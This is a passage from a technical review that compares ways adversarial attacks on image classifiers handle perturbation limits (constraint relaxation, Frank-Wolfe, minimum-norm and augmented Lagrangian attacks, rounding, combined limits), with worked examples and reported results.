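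The team also used RGD to generate examples for adversarial training, and reports robust accuracy 1.7 to 16.8 points higher than with PGD. These figures are hard to interpret, because the team measured robust accuracy only with ten-step PGD, the kind of attack that RGD is supposed to improve on.

### A limit that widens and narrows on a schedule

In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the image itself exceed the perturbation limit during the search. Like CGD but unlike RGD, their Constraint Relaxation Attack therefore computes gradients at images outside the limit.

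The attack first runs PGD and uses the result to rank the wrong classes by probability. It then targets the most probable ones in turn, starting each time from the original image. Each iteration takes a sign step that favours the target over the correct class, then clips the image to the current bound. The attack also clips a copy to the true limit and stops if that copy fools the network.

Each target gets up to 150 iterations, in five intervals of 30. The step size α is ε/2 in the first interval and halves at the start of each later one. Within each interval, the bound is ε + α for the first ten iterations, ε for the next ten, ε − α for one iteration, and ε for the last nine. The table gives the bounds in brightness levels for ε = 8/255.

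| Iterations | Step size | First ten | Next ten | One iteration | Last nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 31–60 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 61–90 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 91–120 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 121–150 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.75 | 8 |

A mid-grey channel whose gradient is always positive rises to 12 levels above its original value in three iterations. It drops to 8 at iteration 11 and to 4 at iteration 21, then returns to 8 one iteration later. Stepping outside the limit makes no difference to this channel, so any gain must come from its effect on other channels' gradients, as in CGD.

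Pan and colleagues call the single narrow iteration a partial restart. In the first interval, it pulls every channel to within 4 levels of the original image, so the attack needs a smaller change to reverse a channel that had settled at a bound.

### What the ablation isolates

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of the moving bound by removing it and keeping every other setting the same. They tested three leading networks for CIFAR-10 and three for CIFAR-100.

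| Network | Robust accuracy, moving bound | Fixed bound | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 73.59% | 73.71% | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, second | 71.85% | 72.12% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, third | 71.42% | 71.61% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, first | 42.57% | 42.76% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, second | 39.13% | 39.27% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, third | 38.67% | 38.85% | 0.18 |

The moving bound helped on all six networks, by the equivalent of 12 to 27 images in a test set of 10,000. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The figure for the second CIFAR-100 network is 39.10% in the paper's main results and 39.13% in this comparison, which suggests that repeated measurements differ by much less than the gain. The attack beat AutoAttack on 95 of 105 networks overall, but with a fixed bound it was no stronger than AutoAttack on any of these six.

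This is better evidence about leaving the permitted set than anything in the CGD experiments. However, Pan and colleagues seem to have removed the widening and the narrowing together, so some of the gain could come from the partial restart, which doesn't take the search outside the limit.

They also added the moving bound to the Auto-PGD component of AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell from 67.73% to 67.70% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 67.31% to 67.26% on another. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its component attacks succeeds, so Auto-PGD itself may have improved by more than this. The improvement was at most 0.08 and 0.09 points, because Auto-PGD with the DLR loss had already lowered robust accuracy to 67.78% and 67.35% on its own.

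Pan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the moving bound depends on the attack. Auto-PGD's momentum and its returns to the best image may already prevent some of the poor results that the moving bound would. The paper includes no comparison with CGD.

### Earlier attacks that start with a larger limit

Other attacks had temporarily widened the limit before Pan and colleagues presented this as their key insight. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the technique in a version of Auto-PGD for ℓ1 limits. The attack spends 30% of its iterations with a limit of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and 40% with ε. Before each reduction, it projects the current image onto the smaller permitted set and continues from there. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's comparison, this attack was stronger than the same attack with a constant limit.

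They reasoned that the best permitted images probably lie on edges and corners of the ℓ1 permitted set, where a search may need many iterations to find them, but well inside a larger ℓ1 ball. This argument is weaker for ℓ∞, because a sign step followed by a clip moves channels to their bounds almost immediately.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) nevertheless found in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that shrinking the limit during the search helps under ℓ∞. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an attack must change a hundred thousand or more decisions in one image. They noticed that Auto-PGD sometimes got stuck whichever loss it used. At larger limits the attack eventually broke every prediction, so the gradients still contained useful information.

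They therefore used limits of 2ε, 1.5ε and ε, again for 30%, 30% and 40% of the iterations. With ε = 8/255 and 300 iterations, that means 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. They compared this schedule with 300 iterations at a constant ε and with three random starts of 100 iterations each. The shrinking limit gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, and the improvement was especially large at ε = 12/255.

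In this experiment the attack, the losses and the number of iterations were the same. The limit was never narrower than ε, so the partial restart that complicates the ablation by Pan and colleagues did not affect the results. The benefit was probably larger because changing so many decisions at once is difficult, which leaves a standard search more room for improvement.

Recent attacks still differ in how they treat the limit. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) is closer to CGD, because its loss penalizes broken constraints and it adjusts the weights of these penalties during the search. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) instead enforces every limit after each update.

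### Why might leaving the permitted set help?

Pan and colleagues suggest that widening the limit gives the attack more space to search, lets it escape local optima, and exploits the fact that defenders train networks only on perturbations within ε.

To support the first explanation, they calculate that widening the limit multiplies the volume of the search space by ((ε + α)/ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of channels. For CIFAR-10 in the first interval, this is 1.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁵⁴¹. The calculation is correct but explains very little, because the attack visits only ten images per interval under the wider bound and none of the extra volume contains a permitted adversarial example.

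The volume also grows much faster with image size than the attack's results improve. For a 224 by 224 colour image the factor is about 10²⁶⁵⁰⁰, but on the five leading ImageNet networks the attack ranged from 0.06 points worse than AutoAttack to 0.10 points better. This is only weak evidence against the volume argument, because the comparison involves the whole attack and not just the moving bound.

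Escape from local optima is easier to demonstrate. Suppose two pixels' changes, a and b, must each stay between −1 and 1, and the attacker wants to maximise

a²/2 + 3ab − 2.5a + 5b.

The best permitted point is (1, 1), with a value of 6. Another point, (−1, 1), is a local maximum with a value of 5. The search below starts at (0, 0) and takes sign steps of 0.5. In the second version, the bound is 1.5 for ten iterations and then 1, as in the first 20 iterations of the Constraint Relaxation Attack.

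| Iteration | Constant bound | Value | Wider bound | Value after clipping to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 3.125 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 3.125 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (−1, 1) | 5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (−1, 1.5) | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 4.875 |
| 8 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (1, 1.5) | 6 |
| 11 | (−1, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | 6 |

The slope for a is a + 3b − 2.5. At (−1, 1) it is −0.5, which pushes a against its lower bound. Once b has risen to 1.5, the slope at a = −1 is +1, so a starts to increase. By the time the bound returns to 1, the search has passed the valley that separated it from the better point. Narrowing the bound to 0.5 for one iteration would not have helped, because the search would have gone straight back to (−1, 1).

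RGD could not escape from (−1, 1) either. It computes its gradient at the clipped image, so the slopes would stay at −0.5 and +2, and the hidden perturbation would move further outside the box without changing the image. RGD would also be stuck at any other point that meets the first-order conditions for a constrained maximum. Its gains must therefore come from taking a different or faster route through the box. CGD, like the Constraint Relaxation Attack, can benefit from gradients outside the box.

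The segmentation results support this explanation, because neither more iterations nor more random starts did as well as widening the limit. Pan and colleagues found some further evidence on one network, where their attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. When they ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, it failed every time on ten and succeeded with 5% to 47% of the seeds on the other eight. New random starts therefore can't always replace their attack, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the moving bound from that of the attack's other features.

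The third explanation assumes that a network is especially vulnerable just beyond the limit used in its training. If that were the main reason for the gain, widening the limit during the search should help little when the test limit is already beyond the training limit. Croce and colleagues trained their segmentation network at 4/255 and attacked it at 8/255 and 12/255, and widening still helped. This vulnerability therefore can't be the only cause, but it may add to the gain when researchers attack a network at its training limit, as is usual on CIFAR-10.

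A more direct test would train a network at 12/255 and attack it at 8/255, with and without a wider bound of up to 12/255 during the search. The whole search would then stay within the range covered by training. The third explanation would be better if the gain disappeared, and escape from local optima would be better if it remained. Neither paper reports such a test.

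## What other ways of handling the limit exist, and when is an attack principled?

CGD and the Constraint Relaxation Attack let the image leave the permitted set during the search. Frank-Wolfe attacks keep it inside throughout without projection. Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed ε and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Augmented Lagrangian attacks use a penalty but correct it with a multiplier, so the penalty's weight doesn't have to become extreme. Lin and colleagues call CGD "principled" in their paper's title, and comparing it with these alternatives makes that claim easier to judge.

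### Frank-Wolfe attacks: steps towards a corner of the box

Frank and Wolfe published their method in 1956 for general optimisation problems. In each iteration, an attack based on it computes the gradient g and finds the point v in the permitted set that minimises Σ gᵢvᵢ, which is the best point according to the linear estimate. It then moves part of the way there:

xᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − γ)xᵏ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

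The new image lies on the straight line between two permitted images. A box contains every such line, so the search can't leave it.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the rule for targeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. There, v is a corner of the box, with every channel at distance ε from its original value x. Written out, the update is

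xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ − γε · sign(g) − γ(xᵏ − x).

The middle term is a sign step of length γε, much like PGD's. The last term pulls the image towards the original even when the image is well inside the box, as the distance penalty of Szegedy and colleagues does. With γ = 1, a single iteration from the original image is the fast gradient sign method.

Chen and colleagues use a running average of gradients in place of g. They solve the linear problem subject only to the distance limit, so they still have to clip the image to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They could have avoided clipping by choosing v from the full permitted set, where each channel goes to one end of an interval within that range.

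The two-pixel case where PGD never settled shows how the method behaves. The attacker wants to maximise 10a − (b − 0.25)² with a and b between −1 and 1, so the best point is (1, 0.25). A standard choice for γ is 2/(k + 2), with k counted from zero.

| Step | γ | Corner | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
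| 4 | 0.40 | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.29 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.22 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.28 |

Pixel a reaches its bound at once and stays there. Pixel b swings back and forth because each corner depends only on the sign of its slope, but the swings shrink with γ. By step 100, b moves at most about 0.025 per step. The improvement over PGD comes from this shrinking step, not the linear problem.

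Chen and colleagues measure progress with the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest improvement that the linear estimate predicts anywhere in the permitted set. The gap is zero exactly when the image meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For an untargeted attack under an ℓ∞ limit, the gap is the same as the measure c that Wang and colleagues used to monitor PGD.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth, the smallest gap found in T iterations shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so four times as many iterations halve the bound. The bound is also proportional to √((3 − β)/(1 − β)), where β is the weight on earlier gradients in the running average. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 makes the bound about 2.6 times larger. The theory therefore doesn't support using momentum, but they justify it by its faster convergence in practice.

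### What the Frank-Wolfe experiments show

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05 against an undefended network. PGD and Frank-Wolfe both succeeded on every image. PGD needed 8.7 iterations on average and Frank-Wolfe 4.8, but a version of PGD with momentum needed only 5.0. The clearest difference was in the largest change to any channel, which averaged 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.049 for PGD. The smaller change is useful to an attacker who wants it to be less visible, but it doesn't matter in a test at a fixed ε.

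Their black-box experiment is more informative about strength, because not every attack succeeded. The attacks estimated gradients from the network's outputs, using at most 50,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 88.0% for an attack based on PGD, and used about 43% fewer queries. Both estimated the gradient in a similar way, but Frank-Wolfe also keeps a running average that reduces the noise in the estimates, which may explain some of the gain.

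Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared Frank-Wolfe with PGD on three models. They set out to study ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, but these comparisons all use ℓ1. The table shows accuracy at the largest limit for each model.

| Model and data | ℓ1 limit | Steps | Before attack | After PGD | After Frank-Wolfe |
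|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | 0.5 | 3 | 92.68% | 92.63% | 87.21% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 10 | 94.37% | 94.19% | 92.08% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 5 | 97.28% | 97.28% | 97.21% |

Frank-Wolfe was stronger on all three networks, but neither attack did much damage to the two larger ones. An ℓ1 limit of 64/255 allows a total change of only about 0.25 across the whole image. Shifting every channel of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a total change nearly 400 times as large.

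The ten-step results for the Vision Transformer are probably a copying error, because the accuracies at all four limits are identical to those for ResNet-56. As reported, they look much better for Frank-Wolfe, with accuracy falling to 92.08%.

Frank-Wolfe does better there because of the shape of the ℓ1 set. A linear function is smallest at a corner of this set, where one channel has the entire allowance. On ResNet-56, Frank-Wolfe changed fewer than three channels on average, while PGD changed 2,957. PGD spread the same small total over almost the whole image, including many channels that hardly affected the loss. The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD that Croce and Hein published in 2021 would have been a stronger baseline.

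Korotkova and Katrutsa also report that Frank-Wolfe is much faster than PGD on ResNet-56, taking about 13 milliseconds per image for ten steps compared with 1.3 seconds. Projection can't be the main reason, because the fast gradient sign method, which needs no ℓ1 projection, took 154 milliseconds for its single step, about 120 times as long as one Frank-Wolfe step. The gap more likely comes from how they implemented the attacks. On the Vision Transformer, Frank-Wolfe was only slightly faster, taking 1.94 seconds for five steps compared with 2.09 for PGD.

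They also tested a version with momentum and another that can move away from a bad corner chosen in an earlier step, but neither was clearly stronger than the basic method. We can't tell from these white-box experiments whether Frank-Wolfe finds more adversarial examples than PGD on an adversarially trained network at a fixed ℓ∞ limit, which is how Lin and colleagues tested CGD.

### Minimum-norm attacks: weighing distance against misclassification

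A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ subject to the network misclassifying x + δ. If the smallest perturbation it finds for an image is 5/255, the network fails on that image at every limit from 5/255 upwards. A single run therefore gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD and CGD need a new run for each. This problem is harder, because the attack must find the edge of the misclassified region rather than any point inside it.

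Carlini and Wagner solve it with a weighted sum. They minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a classification loss that is positive until the target class leads. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they replace the image with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives pixel values between 0 and 1. This change of variables enforces only the pixel range, and distance is still a weighted term in the loss.

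Choosing the weight c takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, which took 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations each when they compared loss functions.

They also compared three ways of enforcing the pixel range, with everything else held the same. With the Carlini-Wagner loss and a random target, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with projection after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. When the clipping is inside the loss, a channel beyond its bound has zero slope and can get stuck. RGD avoids this by adding the gradient at the clipped image directly to its hidden perturbation.

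So projection did as well as the smoother method, even though Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser and had warned that clipping could disturb its momentum. This is relevant to CGD, which combines Adam with a penalty partly to avoid clipping at each step. The result is for the pixel range rather than an ε limit, but the two are the same kind of constraint, and most pixels in a handwritten digit start at or near a bound.

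The same change of variables could enforce a fixed ℓ∞ limit. Setting x′ᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ) · ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), where lᵢ and uᵢ are the channel's bounds, would keep every channel in its interval without a penalty or a clip. But tanh flattens near the bounds, where strong ℓ∞ attacks leave most channels. A channel 99% of the way across its interval responds to a change in wᵢ only 4% as much as one in the middle.

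### Adjusting the distance instead of a weight

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* presents an attack, DDN, that avoids the search for c. On MNIST, the best c for Carlini and Wagner's attack varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of more than 65,000. DDN has no such weight. Each iteration does the following:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient.
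2. If the previous image fooled the network, multiply the current distance ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 length is exactly ε, and clip the image to the pixel range.

Here γ is a small constant. Near the decision boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure, and each pair of steps multiplies ε by 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, ε falls by 0.25% every two iterations until the attack can no longer easily get back across the boundary. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took DDN less than 10 minutes and Carlini and Wagner's attack more than 35 hours.

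DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the altered values. Its attack, FMN, projects the perturbation only when it is longer than ε, which gives the search more freedom than always rescaling to length ε.

FMN also estimates ε from the network until it finds its first adversarial example. It divides the correct class's lead by the size of the gradient, which for ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute entries. If the lead is 0.6 and the sum is 30, the linear estimate is that changing every channel by another 0.02, or about five brightness levels, would remove the lead. FMN then sets ε to the current distance plus this amount. After the first success, it raises and lowers ε by small percentages as DDN does, but the percentages shrink over the run so that ε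 oscillates less.

*HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up, describes a version that starts with no distance limit so that the early search can explore freely. The shrinking limits of Croce and colleagues also give the search some early freedom, but they end at a chosen limit, while this version looks for the smallest limit that works.

Pintor and colleagues report that FMN found smaller perturbations in less time than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and was about as good as the best ℓ2 attacks. DDN and FMN both made minimum-norm attacks faster by replacing a penalty with projection, the reverse of what CGD does.

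### Augmented Lagrangian attacks: a multiplier beside the penalty

In the earlier one-channel example, a squared penalty with weight c = 10 left an overrun of 0.05 beyond the bound u. Reducing the overrun to half a brightness level, where rounding can remove it, requires c = 255.

Such a large weight c makes the search difficult because the loss curves so sharply beyond the bound that ordinary gradient steps overshoot unless the step size is below 1/c. Raising c from 10 to 255 cuts the largest usable step from 0.1 to about 0.004, and the smaller step also slows the channels that are inside their intervals.

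An augmented Lagrangian method adds a term with its own adjustable weight μ, called a multiplier. Near or above the bound, the search minimises

−x′ + μ(x′ − u) + c(x′ − u)².

The overrun is now (1 − μ)/(2c) instead of 1/(2c). The method starts with μ = 0, runs the search until it settles, and then adds 2c times the overrun to μ. In the example, the first round ends with an overrun of 0.05, so μ rises to 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1. In the second round, the multiplier exactly cancels the slope that was pushing the channel outwards, so the overrun is zero with c still at 10.

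One update is enough only because the classification loss has a constant slope. If the loss curved as strongly as the penalty, each update would halve the remaining overrun. Either way, the multiplier can bring the overrun to or near zero without the extreme weight that a plain penalty would need. The multiplier can also fall again if the channel moves inside its interval, whereas CGD never raises its classification weight after lowering it.

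Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, applied the method to minimum-norm attacks. They put the multiplier on misclassification and not on distance, so their attack, ALMA, doesn't directly test the cure for overrun described above. It minimises

D(x′, x) + P(d, ρ, μ),

where D is the distance and d is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, divided by a difference of logits to cancel their scale. P is a penalty that rises with d. Its slope at d = 0 equals the multiplier μ, and a second parameter, ρ, controls how quickly that slope changes. The multiplier takes the place of the weight c in Carlini and Wagner's sum, and the attack adjusts it during a single run.

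For example, suppose μ and ρ are both 1. If the correct class leads with d = 0.5, the slope of P is 2.125, so μ increases and misclassification gets more weight. If the network already misclassifies the image with d = −0.5, the slope is 0.44, so μ decreases and distance gets more weight.

The textbook version of the method was not competitive because it solves a complete minimisation problem before each change to the multiplier, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred iterations. Rony and colleagues instead updated the image and the multiplier together in every iteration. The multiplier then jumped to very high values, so they replaced it with a running average. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. They also raised ρ by 20% every ten iterations while the attack had found no adversarial example and d wasn't falling fast enough.

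They compared ALMA with other ℓ2 attacks on three networks for each dataset, two of them adversarially trained. All the attacks in the table succeeded on more than 99% of images. The distances are medians, averaged over the networks, and smaller is better.

| Attack | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, ImageNet | Gradients per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.40 | 0.57 | 7,974 |
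| DDN | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, repeated at different ε | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,321 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.40 | 0.38 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

ALMA matched Carlini and Wagner's distance on CIFAR-10 with about one eightieth of the gradients, but it was no stronger than Auto-PGD, which projects the image in every iteration. Auto-PGD took more computation only because Rony and colleagues had to rerun it for each candidate ε, which a test at one fixed limit doesn't require. On MNIST, ALMA did better, with a distance of 1.61 compared with 2.52 for Auto-PGD. These comparisons don't include ℓ∞ results.

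Rony and colleagues keep pixel values in range by clipping, which they call a simple projection. There is little reason to do anything more complicated when each value only has to stay between fixed bounds. Multipliers are more useful for limits without an easily computed projection, and ALMA also works with measures of visible colour difference and perceptual similarity.

### Three tests of a principled attack

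"Principled" has no agreed definition in this field. Three questions cover most of what Lin and colleagues seem to mean by it:

- Does the loss reach zero exactly when the attacker succeeds?
- Does the direction of the search take account of the limit?
- Is the result guaranteed to obey the limit?

| Attack | Zero loss exactly on success? | Direction accounts for the limit? | Result sure to obey it? |
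|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | With a suitable loss | The gradient doesn't, the clipped step does | Yes |
| CGD | Partly | Only for channels already outside | Only after clipping |
| Frank-Wolfe | With a suitable loss | Yes | Yes |
| Augmented Lagrangian (ALMA) | No | Yes, through the distance term | No, ε isn't fixed |

Lin and colleagues designed CGD to pass the zero-loss test, and apart from rounding, a zero loss does mean success. But CGD can also succeed while its loss is positive, because it checks for success on a clipped copy of the image. PGD and Frank-Wolfe also pass the zero-loss test if they use the minimal difference loss, since their images are always permitted. They fail with cross-entropy because that loss never reaches zero. ALMA fails too, because its loss includes the distance, which is positive for any altered image.

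CGD is weakest at choosing a search direction. Its boundary term is flat inside the box, so its gradient there contains no more information about the limit than PGD's does. Frank-Wolfe is best at this because it compares all the points in the permitted set when choosing a direction.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* that adding distance to an attack's loss makes the limit soft, which does not guarantee that the final distance is small enough. A tester using ALMA or Carlini and Wagner's attack has to compare the final distance with ε afterwards. CGD's penalty is also soft, and only the clip guarantees that the result stays within the limit.

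### Is projection ad hoc?

Lin and colleagues call clipping an ad hoc operation and say that balancing misclassification against the limit remains a challenge for Auto-PGD. The second claim is hard to accept, because every image Auto-PGD keeps is within the limit, which leaves misclassification as its only goal. The need for balance arises when an attack puts both goals into one loss, as CGD does.

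Projection also has a long history outside this field. Chen and colleagues call projected gradient descent a standard tool for constrained optimisation. Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li (2026), in *Broximal Gradient Descent*, date it to 1960 and note that, under standard assumptions, it converges as fast as unconstrained gradient descent. Its main drawback is that projecting onto some sets takes a lot of computation or is impossible, but projecting onto a box is easy. The points where the method can stop are also known.

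Each step of Richtárik and colleagues' own method minimises the linear estimate over the permitted points within a certain straight-line distance of the current one. If the distance is measured by ℓ∞ instead, with a radius equal to PGD's step size, the solution is exactly PGD's clipped sign step. The clip can therefore be seen as part of solving a constrained problem rather than as a repair made afterwards. Frank-Wolfe solves the same problem without the distance limit.

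This defence has limits. Chen and colleagues point out that PGD as attackers use it isn't quite the textbook method, and that the convergence guarantees don't cover its sign steps of constant length. Auto-PGD's rules for halving its step size are also heuristics.

CGD similarly mixes theory and improvisation. Penalty methods are as well established as projection, but CGD's schedule for its threshold and weight is a heuristic. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* calls the choice of a penalty's weight "ad hoc". CGD still clips every image it tests. Parts of both attacks can fairly be called ad hoc, but the term fits CGD's schedule better than it fits projection onto a box.

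### Does being principled make an attack stronger?

The evidence suggests that handling the limit in a principled way doesn't reliably make an attack stronger. The textbook augmented Lagrangian method was uncompetitive until Rony and colleagues changed it in ways that its theory doesn't cover. The Constraint Relaxation Attack moves its bound on a fixed schedule that has no convergence theory, yet moving the bound made the attack stronger. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the choice of classification loss mattered more than the method of enforcing the pixel range.

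The theory is local, so it doesn't predict which of many local optima a search will reach. An attack that passes all three tests can therefore still end at a poor one.

The theory does predict how much adjustment an attack will need and how it is likely to fail. A penalty with a fixed weight requires a search for that weight, whereas projection has no weight to choose. An attack that works only with careful tuning can easily make a new defence look stronger than it is. In Rony and colleagues' MNIST tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 3% of images against one defended network, while ALMA succeeded on all of them with the same settings it used elsewhere.

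A tester can also compute the Frank-Wolfe gap for the last permitted image of any attack, including CGD's clipped copy. If the attack failed and the gap is large, the search stopped too early and should run for longer. If the gap is close to zero, more iterations from that point will probably achieve little, and a new starting point or a temporarily wider limit is a better option. The tester should check the gradient too, because a defence that makes the gradient vanish brings the gap to zero without making the network harder to fool.

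## What changes when the limit is not a simple ball?

Clipping works well under an ℓ∞ limit because each channel has its own interval and can be corrected separately. Other limits don't divide up this way. An image file holds only whole brightness levels, a test may cap the total change as well as each channel's, and the fields of a loan application have to agree with one another. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), PGD produced no valid adversarial applications against a network that assesses loans, while a search built around the rules for valid applications succeeded for 97% of them. On images, changing how an attack handles the limit usually improves its results by a few tenths of a percentage point.

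### When rounding undoes an attack

An 8-bit image stores brightness in whole levels, so an attack that ends at 120.3 has to round. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage from rounding by choosing values of ε that are whole numbers of levels. Both ends of every interval are then whole numbers, and rounding doesn't change a channel at its bound. ℓ∞ attacks leave most channels at a bound, so rounding affects only the rest.

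They also test a rounded copy in every iteration, so an attack whose copy fails can keep searching.

Gradient-based rounding shifts each channel by 0.499999 of a level, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and then rounds as usual. A channel at 120.3 becomes 121 if the sign is positive, and one at 120.8 becomes 120 if it is negative. Also testing copies rounded this way hardly raised the success rate.

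The paper's formula may have hurt the trial's results. It adds the sign of the gradient of the target class's loss, but a targeted attack tries to lower that loss, and the paper's formula for PGD subtracts the same sign. If the formula was used as written, the extra shift would push every channel in the wrong direction. This could just be a notation error. Either way, a small gain would be unsurprising, because ordinary rounding already had up to 100 chances to succeed in each run.

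Rounding weakens an attack more when it happens only once, after the attack has finished. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven attacks on conventionally trained networks, converted the results to whole numbers, and measured how many still fooled the network. The table shows two of the attacks on one network, Inception-v3.

| Attack and images | Round to nearest | Always down | Always up | By gradient |
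|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-100 | 24.08% | 88.64% | 87.80% | 99.16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ImageNet | 24.59% | 82.00% | 81.37% | 96.32% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 98.21% | 98.42% | 98.32% | 100% |
| PGD, ImageNet | 96.07% | 96.07% | 95.82% | 100% |

Rounding to the nearest level changes the image least, but it is by far the worst choice for the Carlini-Wagner attack. This is probably because the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so many of its changes are smaller than half a level. Suppose two channels start at 120 and the attack moves them to 120.3 and 119.7. Rounding to the nearest level returns both to 120 and erases the perturbation. Rounding down also returns the first to 120, but it moves the second to 119, which more than triples that channel's change.

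Larger changes can keep an attack effective, but they also use up more of its limit. Changing every channel of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by one full level would give an ℓ2 distance of about 0.22. Rony and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.40 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, so rounding could change the distance noticeably. A tester with an ℓ2 limit should measure the distance again after saving the image.

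PGD lost much less, but Zhu and colleagues gave it a maximum perturbation of 0.3. If that is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it is about 76 brightness levels, nearly ten times the limit of 8 used in most CIFAR-10 tests. The survival rates for PGD may not hold at that smaller limit.

Their own method, also called DMS, first rounds by gradient. If the attack still fails, the method scores each channel by its estimated effect on the network's output, adds one level to the best 20%, and then subtracts one level from another 20% chosen in the same way. This raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on ImageNet from 96.32% to 97.59%. But the second stage can change channels that are already whole numbers, and the published algorithm then clips only to the range from 0 to 255, without checking the attack's distance limit. Some of the extra successes may therefore come from a larger perturbation.

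DMS raised the success rate of saved images against other networks by only about one percentage point on average. Most of those images fail or succeed for reasons other than rounding.

### Several limits at once

*Don't Waste the Noise*, a preprint from October 2026, combines three limits. Each channel has a cap on its change, which varies across the image and averages 12 levels; pixel values must stay between 0 and 1; and the average change over all channels may not exceed 4 levels. The last is an ℓ1 limit, so the channels share one total. To use all of it, an attack must change roughly a third of the channels or more.

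After each step, the attack clips to the caps and the pixel range, then projects onto the ℓ1 limit. The result always satisfies all three limits, because ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero. This only moves channels back towards their original values, which can't break a cap or the pixel range.

But the result may not be the nearest permitted image. Suppose two channels have a cap of 1 each and a shared allowance of 1.5, and a step brings their changes to (3, 1).

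| Method | Result | Distance from (3, 1) | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps first, then the shared limit | (0.75, 0.75) | 2.26 | 1.5 |
| Shared limit first, then caps | (1, 0) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Nearest permitted point | (1, 0.5) | 2.06 | 1.5 |

Clipping first turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), which no longer shows that the step favoured the first channel. The ℓ1 projection then takes 0.25 from each channel, giving (0.75, 0.75). In the opposite order, the ℓ1 projection produces (1.5, 0), with the whole allowance in the first channel, and the cap then reduces this to (1, 0), leaving a third of the allowance unused.

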